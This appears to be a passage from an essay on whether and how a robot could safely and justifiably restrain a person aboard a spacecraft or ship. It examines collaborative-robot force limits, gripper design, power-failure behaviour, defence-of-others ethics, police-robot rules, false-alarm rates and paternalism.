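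$$v_{max}=\frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}$$

In clamped contact the body part has a wall or another part of the robot behind it and cannot recoil. It behaves as if its mass were infinite, so $1/m_H$ disappears:

$$v_{max}=\frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k\,m_R}}$$

Suppose a robot arm bumps into someone's chest. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's values for the chest as a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. For the robot, the specification takes half the mass of the moving parts and adds the load, so an arm with 30 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load counts as 20 kg. If the person is free to recoil, the transient limit of 280 N applies and the arm may travel at up to 0.48 metres per second. If their back is against a bulkhead and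 the force must never exceed the sustained limit of 140 N, the maximum is 0.20 metres per second. Most of that drop comes from the lower force limit, since the loss of recoil alone reduces the speed by only 18 per cent.

The formula's accuracy depends on the masses put into it. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe the half-the-mass rule as conservative, but Zanella and colleagues point out that in some positions the arm hits harder than the rule predicts, which makes the calculated speed unsafe. They also note that the specification has no separate formula for clamped contact, and recommend using the formula above.

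The formula is more fundamentally limited for restraint because it covers only the robot's initial contact with the person. Once the gripper has closed, its speed is close to zero, so it meets the formula's limit however hard its motors squeeze. From then on, safety depends on the limits for sustained contact.

### Pulling against a cuff

If a person pulls away from a cuff that the robot has closed around their wrist, one side of the wrist bears the whole load. The sustained force limit is 160 N, and the lower of the two pressure limits is 180 N/cm².

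If the load falls on a metal rim 1 millimetre wide and 5 centimetres long, the contact area is 0.5 cm², and the pressure limit allows a pull of only 90 N, about the weight of 9 kg. A padded band of the same length but 3 centimetres wide has an area of 15 cm². The pressure limit alone would allow a pull of 2,700 N, but the force limit caps it at 160 N, when the average pressure is only 11 N/cm². Widening and padding the cuff therefore raises the permitted pull only until it reaches 160 N. DGUV keeps the separate force limit because a soft, broad contact can still overload the deeper tissue.

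A robot that kept to these limits would have to give way whenever someone pulled on one wrist with more than the weight of 16 kg. An adult with both feet against a wall could probably pull that hard, and one who collapsed certainly would. If a 70 kg person collapsed while the robot held one wrist above their head, the cuff would carry about 690 N, more than four times the force limit. The average pressure would be 46 N/cm² across the padded band, a quarter of the pressure limit, and about 1,370 N/cm² on the metal rim, over seven times the limit. The pressure at the edge of a real cuff would be higher than these averages.

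Exceeding a factory limit makes pain likely but doesn't mean a bone will break. To be useful, a grip would often have to be strong enough to cause pain but not serious injury, and the factory limits don't show how wide that range is.

### Why the factory limits do not certify restraint

Factory guidance is based on the assumption that a person touched by a robot wants to get away and should be able to. DGUV tells designers to minimize clamping, confine any that remains to the arms and hands, and give a trapped worker a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. It lists the lack of any means of freeing oneself as a hazard, and a restraint robot would create that hazard deliberately. ISO limits the 2016 specification to industrial robots but notes that its principles may be useful elsewhere.

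The limits are also poorly suited to restraint because they are based on pain, and pressure that barely hurts can still interfere with breathing. The 210 N limit for the back is close to the heavier weight in Theodore Chan's volunteer experiments, which did not test exhausted people. The neck has a higher force limit than the chest, which makes sense for a knock to the muscle, but steady pressure around the neck can obstruct blood flow or the airway without hurting the muscle much. DGUV rules out any contact with the larynx, but a robot could stay within every limit in the table and still suffocate the person it was holding.

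Pain also protects a factory worker by making them pull away. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, measured the pressure at which collisions began to hurt 90 Korean men, assuming that pain begins before even a mild injury. If so, someone who notices the pain can pull away before being injured. A drunk, delirious or terrified person may not notice it, or may fight harder because of it, and a person in a closed gripper cannot pull away. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, tested impacts and pinching on more than 100 people between 2015 and 2019 to calculate limits for all 29 places. Those results strengthen the evidence for factories, but they come from volunteers who were not fighting a grip.

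The limits have three other gaps that matter when a robot grips a limb. The sustained limits do not depend on duration, so 160 N on a wrist complies whether it lasts two seconds or an hour. They also cover pressing but not twisting, and a person who rolls over while a robot holds their forearm in place could damage their elbow or shoulder without much pressure on the skin. Finally, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) cites laboratory tests on tissue in which the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage from sharp or edged objects in clamped contact. When the body part could move away, critical skin injuries occurred only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher.

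Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose measuring how far a contact force lies below its limit, but only for blunt impacts and sustained contact. They say clamping requires additional criteria. They also want any safety claim to specify the intended users, the task and the permitted kinds of contact. For a restraint robot, the intended user would be someone fighting it, and nobody has yet worked out what the clamping criteria should be.

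### Soft arms let go and stiff arms injure

Even with suitable limits, a designer would have to decide how far the robot should give way when the person pulls. *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024) distinguishes compliant actuators, which move when pushed, from stiff ones, which hold their position against outside forces up to the limit of their strength. Many robots can also imitate either type through software. Impedance control makes the arm behave as if it were attached to its target position by a spring and a damper (a device that resists fast movement). *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review of robots that touch people, describes the aim as an arm that is soft when pushed and stiff when it needs to apply force.

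A restraint robot would have to yield to a person's pushes and resist them at the same time. With a soft virtual spring of 400 N per metre, someone pulling at the wrist limit of 160 N would move the gripper 40 centimetres, which might be enough to reach the hatch handle. A spring 20 times stiffer would limit the movement to 2 centimetres, but every jerk would load the person's wrist and the joints above it.

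The stiff arm is dangerous even when it is still, because someone thrashing inside a loose, rigid cuff could hurt themselves against it. Thumm and colleagues give 1.6 metres per second as an example of how fast a safety system might assume a body part can travel. For the forearm, the specification uses a stiffness of 40 N per millimetre and an effective mass of 2 kg. With these values and a robot too heavy and rigid to move, the collision formula gives a peak force of about 450 N when the forearm hits the robot, which is above the transient limit of 320 N.

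Stopping a whole body takes more distance than stopping an arm. A 70 kg crewmate drifting through a module at 1 metre per second has 35 joules of kinetic energy. If a robot fixed to the wall catches them by one outstretched wrist and resists with a constant 160 N, it needs 22 centimetres to stop them. The doubled limit for the first half-second would cut this to 11 centimetres. If the robot's arm gave way by only 2 centimetres, it would exert an average of 1,750 N. In practice the person's elbow and shoulder would absorb some of the shock, which could injure those joints.

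There are partial remedies. Farajtabar and Charbonneau describe actuators with adjustable stiffness, so an arm could catch someone softly and then stiffen. Designers could also program the robot to follow the person freely in most directions and resist only movement towards the hatch. Two grippers could share the load, much as the military handbooks assign at least four people to restrain a violent patient, but holding a limb at both ends creates new ways to bend it. Even with these measures, if the person keeps pulling at the force limit, the robot must either give way or exceed the limit.

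### Keeping track of a limb

All the limits depend on the body part, so the robot has to detect which part it is touching. A few centimetres of error can put a gripper meant for the upper arm against the neck. A wrist moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 16 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

Tracking a person gets harder as the robot comes closer, because the two bodies block the camera's view. Shibata, Amaya and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction*, report that standard software for estimating a person's pose fails at close range, when accuracy matters most. They trained a humanoid robot on recordings of pairs of people and taught it to predict the movements of a partner it could only partly see. Using only its own sensors, the robot gave high-fives, hugs, handshakes and pats on the back, and linked arms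 with people.

That accuracy is impressive for cooperative contact but well short of what a hold would need. In simulation, the robot achieved about 75 per cent of the contact success of a version that knew its partner's exact position and movement, even though a touch could count as successful when it was up to 30 centimetres off target. An error of that size could put a hand meant for the shoulder on the throat. The robot also learned from people who were trying to complete the same hug or handshake. A person being restrained is trying to make the contact fail, so predictions learned from cooperative partners could be wrong during a struggle.

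Sensors in the gripper could help after the first contact, since they don't need a clear view. They would detect that the robot was holding something and measure how hard it was gripping, but they might not detect whether the person's chest was twisting into a position that made breathing difficult.

### What robots have done with human bodies

Farajtabar and Charbonneau judged in 2024 that deliberate physical contact between robots and people was still at an early stage of development. Researchers have since made robots gentler and better at recognising danger, but the conditions in published experiments are still far from those of a struggle.

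Some of the lowest measured forces come from robots taking objects out of people's hands. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small robot arm through trial and error in simulation to pick small objects from an open palm. The training rewarded the arm for reaching the object and keeping contact gentle, and a separate controller then capped its kinetic energy at 0.3 joules. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the force on the hand stayed below 10 N, against a discomfort threshold of 50 N. Ten newtons is about the weight of a one-litre bottle of water, and anyone could pull free of it. The participants were holding their hands out to the robot, so the trials did not test contact with a struggling person.

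In the simulations, an arm rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded 50 N in 52 per cent of attempts. Adding a reward for gentleness cut this to 13 per cent, and further adjustments cut it to 0.2 per cent. A restraint robot rewarded mainly for keeping hold would probably learn to use force in the same way.

Thumm and colleagues took a more formal approach, using a safety system that calculates, at least several times a second, every position the robot and person could reach in the next moment. The system checks whether a collision could trap a body part, and slows the robot until its energy is below the pain or injury threshold for that kind of contact. If the system cannot prove that the next movement is safe, the robot makes a braking movement that the system has already checked. The proof holds only while sensors measure the person's pose within a known error and delay. The researchers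 met this condition with a motion-tracking system.

Thumm and colleagues build on earlier work that treats a fully stopped robot as safe. That is reasonable when the person can step away, but a robot that stops with its gripper closed around an arm is still holding the arm. This is the main obstacle to using their system for restraint. The system also limits only the initial impact and leaves sustained clamping force to another method, so it could make the approach to a person safer without making the hold safe.

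Humanoid robots have begun to use more of their bodies when they touch people. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) describes a controller that lets the shoulders, elbows and hands give way together during tasks such as hugging someone or helping them stand up. Earlier methods usually controlled force only at the hand. A hug is more like a restraint than a handover is, because the arms surround the person, but it puts pressure on the trunk, which a restraint should not do. A person who wants a hug also leans in and stands still, unlike someone who is struggling.

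A few research groups have had robots grasp human limbs, mostly to care for or rescue people who do not resist:

- *Manip4Care* (2025) describes how a robot with two flat fingers can choose where to hold the limb of someone lying down or sitting. It scans the surface for opposite points that the fingers can squeeze, then selects a grasp roughly at right angles to the limb and far enough from the joint to give it leverage.
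- In *Finding Biomechanically Safe Trajectories for Robot Manipulation of the Human Body* (2023), a robot arm took hold of a real person's resting arm and moved it along planned paths. For one movement, raising the arm from beside the body until it pointed straight up, the researchers estimated the forces on the shoulder and elbow.
- *A High-Fidelity Simulation Framework for Grasping Stability Analysis in Human Casualty Manipulation* (2024) covers a simulated robot hand that grasped a virtual casualty's arm and pulled it 2 centimetres towards the wrist.

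The methods would be useful in a restraint robot, particularly the estimates of joint force, which the factory limits omit. But the leverage that helps a robot lift a limp arm also makes it easier for a struggling person to wrench their own shoulder, and a path planned in advance is of little use once the person is controlling where the arm goes.

In the most vigorous test, described in *Flexible Morphing Aerial Robot with Inflatable Structure for Perching-based Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a flying robot used inflatable limbs to cling to a human arm while the arm swung and rotated. It stayed on at accelerations of up to 14.7 metres per second squared, about one and a half times the acceleration due to gravity. But the arm was carrying the robot, so the robot needed only enough grip to support its own weight. To stop the arm, a robot would have to withstand the person's strength and be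 braced against something solid.

### Anchors, decks and falling robots

In orbit, a robot that isn't attached to anything can barely restrain anyone. If a free-floating 20 kg robot grabs a 70 kg crewmate who is drifting towards a hatch at 1 metre per second, the pair continue in the same direction at 0.78 metres per second. The robot would need thrusters, or would have to anchor itself to a rail or wall before it touched the person. If it used an anchor, the anchor would have to withstand any force the person could exert, including a push off the opposite wall with both legs. The longer the arm between the anchor and the gripper, the greater the turning force on the anchor.

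A fixed rail solves much of this problem but limits where the robot can help. A mobile robot would have to release one handhold to reach the next, and would be weakest while doing so. It should therefore secure itself before reaching for the person, even though that takes longer.

On a ship or aircraft, the danger is that the robot falls. A two-legged robot stays upright by making constant small corrections. Someone pulling on its arm disturbs them, and a rolling deck would disturb them further. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* calls whole-body balance a significant challenge for a robot that also has to yield, though it cites a controller designed to stay upright under large, unpredictable forces from a human partner. If the robot landed on the person, its weight could recreate the pressure that makes prone restraint dangerous. Any robot heavier than about 21 kg could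 exceed the force limit in the table just by resting on someone's back, and the impact of the fall would add to that force.

ISO 25785-1, a proposed safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, was still a committee draft in June 2026. No ISO safety standard covered these robots when it was proposed. ISO explained in the proposal that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots that move around, and that ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, does not cover industrial settings. Novanta, a parts supplier that sits on the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would end in mid-2028. The standard would give a shipbuilder a useful starting point on balance and falls. However, ISO limits the draft to robots that travel on the ground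 in industrial environments, so it would not apply to a robot holding somebody in orbit, and a standard for industrial work is unlikely to approve restraint anywhere.

For these reasons, a wheeled base with a low centre of gravity or an arm on a fixed rail seems a better choice than a humanoid. A human shape helps little in holding a wrist, and legs give the robot another way to fail.

### When the power fails

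A robot's designers must also decide what the grip does when the power fails. The inflatable robot that perched on a person's arm could maintain the air pressure in its limbs with its pump and valves switched off, which saved energy. In a restraint, the same feature would keep a person trapped until somebody else let the air out.

The argument for a grip that locks when the power fails is that the person may still be dangerous. If the woman at the hatch got her arms free during a blackout, the crew might have only seconds to reach her in the dark. A grip that opened automatically would also give her or a sympathiser a reason to cut the power.

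The argument for a grip that opens when power fails is stronger on a vessel. Power often fails there because of a fire, a flood or another emergency such as a collision, and the person may need to put on a mask or leave the compartment, which they can't do while locked in the robot's grip. The sensors and alarms monitoring them may have failed along with the robot's motors, so nobody would know if they stopped breathing. The death of the Italian patient in his locked belt shows the danger of restraining someone when no one is watching. If the grip opens, the crew can still close a door or hold the person themselves.

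If the robot loses power, the arm's brakes should lock, because under gravity a limp arm could drop onto the person. The gripper should have a spring that opens it unless power is holding it shut. A small battery could delay the opening for a few seconds while an alarm sounds, giving the crew time to respond without leaving the person trapped for long. In addition to any release that a person can order, the gripper should have a mechanical handle that works if the spring jams.

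The same rule should apply when the computer freezes or the force sensor gives implausible readings, because a robot that cannot measure its grip cannot keep it within any limit. Engineers could test all of this safely by cutting the power while the gripper holds an instrumented dummy that pulls as hard as an adult can. A jam is most likely to show up under that load, and an unloaded test could miss it.

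## When may a robot use force to protect others?

Restraining someone needs a justification even if it injures nobody. When the person is endangering others, the usual justification is defence of others, which extends the right of self-defence to a third party acting on a victim's behalf. It applies only if the person poses an unjust threat, the harm is imminent, and force is both necessary to prevent it and proportionate. Lawyers and philosophers developed these conditions for human defenders, so applying them to a robot on a vessel relies on argument rather than evidence about robots.

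### What makes a threat unjust

The psychotic woman pulling herself towards the hatch endangers five crewmates who have done nothing to deserve it, so the threat to them is unjust. It is harder to say whether she has lost her own right not to be harmed. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes three main accounts of when someone becomes liable, which means that defensive force no longer violates their rights:

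- On the culpability account, people are liable only if they are to blame for the threat.
- On the responsibility account, they need not be to blame, but they must be morally responsible. One version requires a sound mind, control over their actions and awareness of the danger.
- On the causal account, associated with the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, it is enough that they will otherwise violate the victim's rights, however innocent they are.

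The woman is liable only on the causal account. On the other two accounts, the crew can still justify holding her as the lesser evil, but they would be overriding a right she still has. The good must therefore far outweigh the harm, as saving five lives outweighs a bruised wrist. She would also have a claim to compensation, and some philosophers think a person in her position may fight back.

A robot has fewer justifications for using force than a crewmate does. Some philosophers argue that victims may give extra weight to their own lives, or to the lives of people close to them, and so may kill an innocent person who threatens them even if this saves only one life. A robot has no life of its own to favour, and philosophers still debate whether people can transfer this permission to a third party. This doesn't affect whether the robot may briefly hold the woman's wrist, but it would matter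 if only a crippling grip could stop her and only one other person were in danger.

### How long to wait

*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) summarises US law as allowing force only when the person using it reasonably believes that physical harm is happening or about to happen. This excludes force used too early or after the danger has passed.

On a vessel, the last chance to prevent harm may come long before the harm. Suppose a crew member announces that he will vent the air tonight, when he will be the only person awake. Nobody will be able to stop him once he reaches the valve, so a rule that made the crew wait until the harm was imminent would not protect them. Legal scholars have debated whether imminence is a good test of whether force is necessary, but courts still apply it.

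But the crew also has options that a threatened person on land may lack. The man cannot leave, and everyone knows where he sleeps. His crewmates can change the rota, lock the valve or sit up with him. An early warning usually justifies taking precautions, but only rarely using force right away. The argument for waiting is even stronger for a robot, because the earlier it acts, the more it relies on predicting what someone will do. It would be safer to let people decide on precautions hours ahead and to consider having the robot restrain him only when harm is seconds away.

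The danger can also end while the fight still appears to be going on. In *Rowe v. United States*, which Zhu and colleagues use as an example, Rowe kicked a man, who then attacked him with a knife. The Supreme Court found that Rowe had regained his right to self-defence by stepping back after the kick. People understand a step back as withdrawal, but nobody can step back in weightlessness. Someone who gives up and lets go of a handrail may drift towards the victim, and a robot that judged only by distance would treat this surrender as an attack.

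### Whether force is needed, and how much

Necessity applies the rule of least restrictive means to defence, taking into account how likely each option is to succeed. In the encyclopedia's example, a victim can either kill an attacker, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving, or break the attacker's arm, with a 10 per cent chance. Killing seems necessary there, but perhaps not if breaking the arm would work 70 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, gripping the woman at the hatch is unnecessary if a door would very probably stop her, even if the grip is slightly more reliable.

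Whether force is justified also depends on choices made before the voyage. A man who destroys his stun gun and then has to shoot his attacker dead can hardly plead that he had no milder option. The same may be true if he expected the attack and deliberately left the stun gun at home. The philosopher Jonas Haeg argues that such choices count against a defender only when the attacker is not culpable, and that even then they make force harder to justify without always ruling it out. A crew member in a psychotic state is not culpable, so an operator that bought a restraint robot but saved money by leaving out a lockable inner door would find it harder to justify using force. This matters somewhat less when the milder option is expensive, as any added weight is on a spacecraft.

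Proportionality limits force even when nothing milder would work. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman may not use a flamethrower to prevent a slap. Restraint is far less dangerous, but it occasionally kills, and that risk is too great to take to prevent a shove in the galley. Philosophers also allow a defender to do a liable attacker more harm than the attacker threatens, but they require harm to someone who is not liable to be much smaller than the harm it prevents. The stricter limit applies to the woman at the hatch on two of the three accounts.

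Domination is a harm to weigh alongside physical injury. *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* (2023) criticises the debate about autonomous weapons for treating death as the model for all harm, and so neglecting goods such as freedom from domination. A robot that caused no injury could still make six people live with the constant possibility that it would seize them.

### A defender that can be replaced

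Human defenders may protect themselves while they protect others. Suppose a man can escape a culpable attacker either by pushing the attacker off a ledge, breaking the attacker's leg, or by jumping off and breaking his own arm. According to the encyclopedia, he may push, even though a broken leg is the worse injury, because the attacker's interests count for less than his own. A robot in his place should jump, because its broken arm would only cost money to repair.

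Zhu and colleagues note that a robot is legally property, with no right to preserve itself. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) uses "robot self-defense" to mean a robot's use of force to protect a person in its care. It leaves out robots that defend only themselves, because these can be repaired or replaced. A robot could therefore be required to put itself between attacker and victim, take blows without returning them, and wait longer than a frightened guard would before using force. An essay on the politics blog Duck of Minerva similarly argues that a police robot's remote operator is under no pressure to shoot before being shot.

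The best reply is that a robot can be replaced only where replacements are available. A crew halfway to Mars cannot get another, and if the robot also repairs the outside of the hull, losing its arm could endanger everyone. A damaged battery might catch fire and contaminate the air the whole crew breathes. Waiting also puts the victim at risk, because a robot that shields someone until it breaks leaves that person to face the attacker alone.

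This reply narrows the argument but does not refute it. The crew should consider damage to the robot only in terms of how it affects people. That might justify considerable force to save the only machine that can repair the air supply, but it would justify none to prevent a dented casing.

### When the robot looks like the attacker

Zhu and colleagues focus mainly on people who defend themselves against robots. They describe each case by who or what poses the threat, who protects and who is protected. In one example, a robot follows someone home at night at what its designers consider a polite distance, then speeds up to pass. The person may reasonably feel stalked and hit the robot. Destroying it can then be a proportionate response even to a fairly minor threat.

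They recommend that companies state publicly that a person's physical safety always matters more than the robot's. They also call for research into robot behaviour that people understand consistently, studies of how attitudes differ between groups, and standards for robots that meet untrained members of the public. They leave robots that protect people to future work, but expect the legal justification for such robots to be much narrower than for people protecting themselves.

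A crew member who sees a restraint robot's gripper coming towards her without explanation may reasonably believe that it will hurt her, and strike it. If the robot treats the blow as evidence that she is dangerous, it will use force to stop aggression that it caused. Resistance to the robot should therefore never count as evidence of a threat to anyone else.

### Judging threat and intent

To apply the four conditions, a person or robot must be able to tell when they hold. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro (2016) doubts that designers can build this ability into a robot. He accepts that a robot might learn to recognise raised hands, but thinks that applying the legal rules on police force raises far subtler problems. He asked robotics researchers to stop designing robots that use violent and lethal force against people, and to consider codes and laws against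 them.

*Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016), a preliminary draft of a related paper, argues that engineers can already build a machine that aims and fires with some accuracy. It is much harder to build one that uses force only when the law considers it necessary, against the right person and in the right amount. Those decisions depend on whether someone can cause harm and intends to, which people judge using many unwritten social expectations. A deaf person may not respond to a shouted order, and a person having a medical emergency may lash out. Cooney and colleagues, citing Asaro's published paper, add that an attacker can disguise a weapon or use an ordinary stick or stone.

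One answer is that a robot may use force if it would do so better than the people who would otherwise use it. Asaro argues in his draft that current police practice is too low a standard. The technical side of his argument is weaker now because software interprets scenes far better than it did in 2016. However, there is no known published test of whether software can distinguish an attack from an innocent act aboard a vessel.

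How far his argument applies to a vessel depends on the kind of danger. Anyone who opens a hatch onto vacuum while others are unprotected will probably kill them, whatever they intend, and pressure sensors can establish most of the relevant facts. The danger of a raised arm in the galley, by contrast, depends almost entirely on what the person means by it. The case for letting a robot act is therefore strongest where it can rely on physical facts about the ship, but in those cases a lock or an interlock could often prevent the harm instead.

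### Proposed rules for police robots

In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remotely controlled robot. According to CNAS (2023), a US think tank, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors later voted 8–3 to let police use robots for lethal force as a last resort, but reversed the decision a week later after a public outcry.

The Policing Project, a US organisation that drafts rules for police, proposes a moratorium on all use of force by police robots. The moratorium would bar police from arming a robot against a person, using it in a way reasonably likely to cause death or injury, or using it to threaten anyone physically. A separate rule, for contact that is not an intentional use of force, says the robot should not deliberately touch people or block their way without consent, except when necessary for their safety in a search and rescue operation, or to keep people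 away from a hazard.

The proposal covers police on land, but it is a useful test for a ship's rules. The exception for hazards might let a robot block the way to an open hatch, but it is unclear whether it would let the robot seize a man who was strangling a crewmate. Seizing him would be a use of force, which the moratorium would forbid if injury were reasonably likely. Most restraints by hospital staff injure nobody, so it is debatable whether injury would be reasonably likely.

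The Policing Project bases its moratorium on poor oversight of police, whom the law often shields from liability, and on too little research into how robots that use force affect people. It also reports a fear that officers will use force more readily against someone they see on a screen. This is less of a concern aboard a small vessel, where that person is a colleague whom everyone sees every day. However, oversight may be worse than on land, because no outsider will examine an incident until months later.

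The case for letting robots use force is that the alternative may be worse. In the law review article *Policing Police Robots*, Elizabeth Joh suggests that robots could make arrests safer for both officers and suspects. In *Robocops to the Rescue?*, Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) see robots as a way to reduce misconduct by reducing face-to-face encounters. Yana Welinder, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, argues that sending a robot instead of an officer may make a threat less immediate and leave time to try something milder than deadly force. Even the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, accepted after Dallas that it might be appropriate for police to kill with a remote-controlled robot in extraordinary situations.

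This argument is stronger on a vessel than in a city. If the robot does nothing, several frightened people may pile on top of the attacker, which can be fatal, as the deaths under human restraint show. A robot that held one forearm and kept away from the trunk might be safer for everyone, including the attacker. But this benefit depends on people using the robot instead of more dangerous force. The Duck of Minerva essay warns that police might keep using lethal force even when a robot has made a non-lethal attempt possible. A crew might also use the robot in quarrels they would once have settled by talking. *No Justice, No Robots* (2023) rejects any collaboration between roboticists and police, but its argument relies on the character of policing and has little bearing on a ship's crew.

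### What the public accepts

Cooney and colleagues searched for research on robots that defend people. They found 198 records after removing duplicates and kept 107. None dealt directly with self-defence as a secondary duty of social robots. The review describes AnBot, a Chinese security robot trialled at an airport, as able to seize people and incapacitate them with a stun gun, but it gives no instance of the robot doing so.

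The team then surveyed 304 people in Japan and 307 in the United States. After removing incomplete responses and those that gave every question the same score, they analysed 299 responses from Japan and 249 from the United States. Each person watched eight animated videos, each eight seconds long, in which an attacker attacked a victim and a defender intervened. The defender was a human, a humanoid robot or a self-driving car, and the force ranged from a push to a gunshot. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they could accept the defender's actions.

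Respondents in Japan and the United States were most accepting when a robot used non-lethal means, such as pushing or disarming, against a lethal attack. They were least accepting of the self-driving car and of a robot that used lethal force. Average acceptance fell below neutral only for the car in Japan. Japanese respondents preferred a human defender to a humanoid robot when each pushed the attacker, while Americans showed no significant preference. Americans were more accepting of lethal force by the robot than Japanese respondents were.

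The comparison between countries is weaker than the sample sizes suggest. The researchers discarded 19 per cent of the American responses but under 2 per cent of the Japanese ones, and more than two-thirds of the American recruits were men, who tend to be more accepting of force. The videos also made the robot's task easy, because the attacker was always obvious, the defender was always right, and no video tested a prolonged hold. The results show that people can accept a robot that correctly stops an attack, but not how many mistaken attacks on innocent people they would tolerate in return.

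### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a robot judges whether each of six crew members is dangerous, once an hour for 500 days. That makes 6 × 24 × 500 = 72,000 judgements. Suppose also that it wrongly flags a harmless person once in 10,000 judgements, that one real emergency occurs, and that the robot has a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. All these inputs are assumptions. The robot would produce about 7.2 false alarms, so the share of its alarms that were true would be

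$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+7.2}\approx 0.12$$

If the robot restrained someone at every alarm, it would wrongly restrain a crew member about seven times, and only about 12 per cent of its alarms would be true. For half of them to be true, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 76,000. These figures assume one emergency per mission, which may be too many. If only one mission in ten had an emergency, about 1.3 per cent of alarms would be true.

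Acting on an alarm can be justified even when few alarms are true. Seven brief, harmless holds might be justified if they prevented six deaths. But the crew could also respond to the same alarm by closing a door and sending someone to look. A 12 per cent chance of danger is an excellent reason to take these milder steps, and since they would usually be enough, it is a poor reason to seize anybody.

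Human confirmation could prevent most wrongful restraints. Suppose a crew member checks every alarm, rejects nine out of ten false ones and mistakenly rejects one in twenty true ones. Wrongful restraints then fall to about 0.7 per mission, and 56 per cent of the confirmed alarms are true. But the chance of catching the real emergency drops from 95 to 90 per cent, and there may not be time for the check when someone is already at the hatch.

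The improvement depends on the person checking independently, for example by looking into the module or calling on the intercom. Someone who sees only the robot's display may repeat its mistake. If they caught only half of the false alarms, about 20 per cent of the alarms they accepted would be real. Cooney and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people in a simulated emergency were willing to follow a robot that had already malfunctioned in front of them. But a crew member who has dismissed seven false alarms may also dismiss the real one.

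The calculation assumes that errors in different hours are independent, but a single cause, such as a crew member's tremor, grief or unusual way of exercising, can mislead the robot for hours or days. If false alarms came in runs of twelve, an average of 7.2 false alarms per mission would mean an average of only 0.6 runs. More than half of missions would have no false alarms, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 if errors were independent. On the remaining missions, the robot might seize the same innocent person many times. Repeated checks would also not reliably catch a missed emergency, because whatever hid the danger during one check may still hide it an hour later.

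Hourly checks would also be far too infrequent to catch most emergencies in time. Checking every minute at the same error rate would give 432 false alarms, though many would be repeats of the same mistake. Designers should state how many separate false alarms a crew can expect per mission, because an error rate that looks tiny per judgement can still produce an intolerable number of them.

### Three hard cases

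Two crewmates are wrestling for fun, and one has the other in a headlock. Cooney and colleagues say that a defensive robot would have to distinguish play-fighting from a real attack, but the movements can be identical. The fight is play if both people have agreed to it and either can stop it. The robot could ask the person in the headlock whether they want help. Several philosophers hold that a valid refusal removes a third party's permission to defend someone, so the robot should normally not intervene if the person cheerfully says no. However, a victim may also say no for fear of what the attacker will do later, and someone being choked may be unable to answer. If there is no answer, the robot should call another crew member at once, because pulling on either wrestler could tighten the hold on the neck.

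A surgeon cutting into an unconscious crewmate presents a different problem, because the patient cannot say whether this is an operation or an attack. The surgeon is cutting deliberately and could kill the patient, but seizing her wrist mid-incision could cause the very injury the robot was there to prevent. The crew could register operations in advance, but there may be no time to do so in an emergency, and a murderer could register one too. A second crew member who knows why the patient is on the table can immediately tell whether it is an operation, but the robot has no comparable way to do so.

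In the last case, a crew member is smashing a wall panel with a metal bar. The panel covers cables that keep the air circulating, so a robot might classify her as a saboteur. She has smelled smoke and is trying to reach a fire before the sensors detect it. The encyclopedia discusses a similar situation, in which an attacker breaks a rescuer's finger, preventing her from saving someone else's life. The lost rescue seems to count among the harms of the attack, although philosophers disagree about how much it should count. If the robot seized the crew member, the harm would likewise include all the injury and damage the fire then caused, and her crewmates would be justified in breaking the robot's arm to free her.

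She might also be wrong, as the Salyut-5 crew may have been about their acrid smell. Then she would be damaging the air system for no reason, and someone would have to stop her before she cut the cables. Her movements and a silent smoke detector wouldn't be enough to show whether she was right. A crewmate could bring an extinguisher, help her take the panel off and look behind it.

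## When may a robot stop people from harming themselves?

Suppose that four astronauts, on different days, float into a small airlock, shut the inner door behind them and reach for the valve that lets the air out. The chamber empties in seconds. Because the inner door is shut, nobody else is in danger, and defence of others gives the robot beside the valve no reason to act. It could still close a padded gripper around the astronaut's forearm. The four people are

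- a mistaken astronaut, who thinks a supply capsule is docked outside and doesn't know that it left an hour ago,
- a psychotic astronaut, who believes that she can breathe in space,
- a suicidal astronaut, who knows what will happen and wants to die, and
- a rescuer, whose spacesuit has a glove that may leak, and who has decided to risk going out for a stranded crewmate.

The robot moves and grips the person in the same way in all four cases, but the justification differs. Paternalism means interfering with people against their will for their own good, and the cases differ in how far the grip actually goes against the person's will.

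### Mill's unsafe bridge

The classic argument against paternalism comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle allows society to use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Others may argue with the person, persuade them or beg them, but not compel them. Mill thought people usually know their own circumstances best, and that outsiders who interfere in someone's private life will probably do so wrongly.

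Mill then considers a man who starts to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

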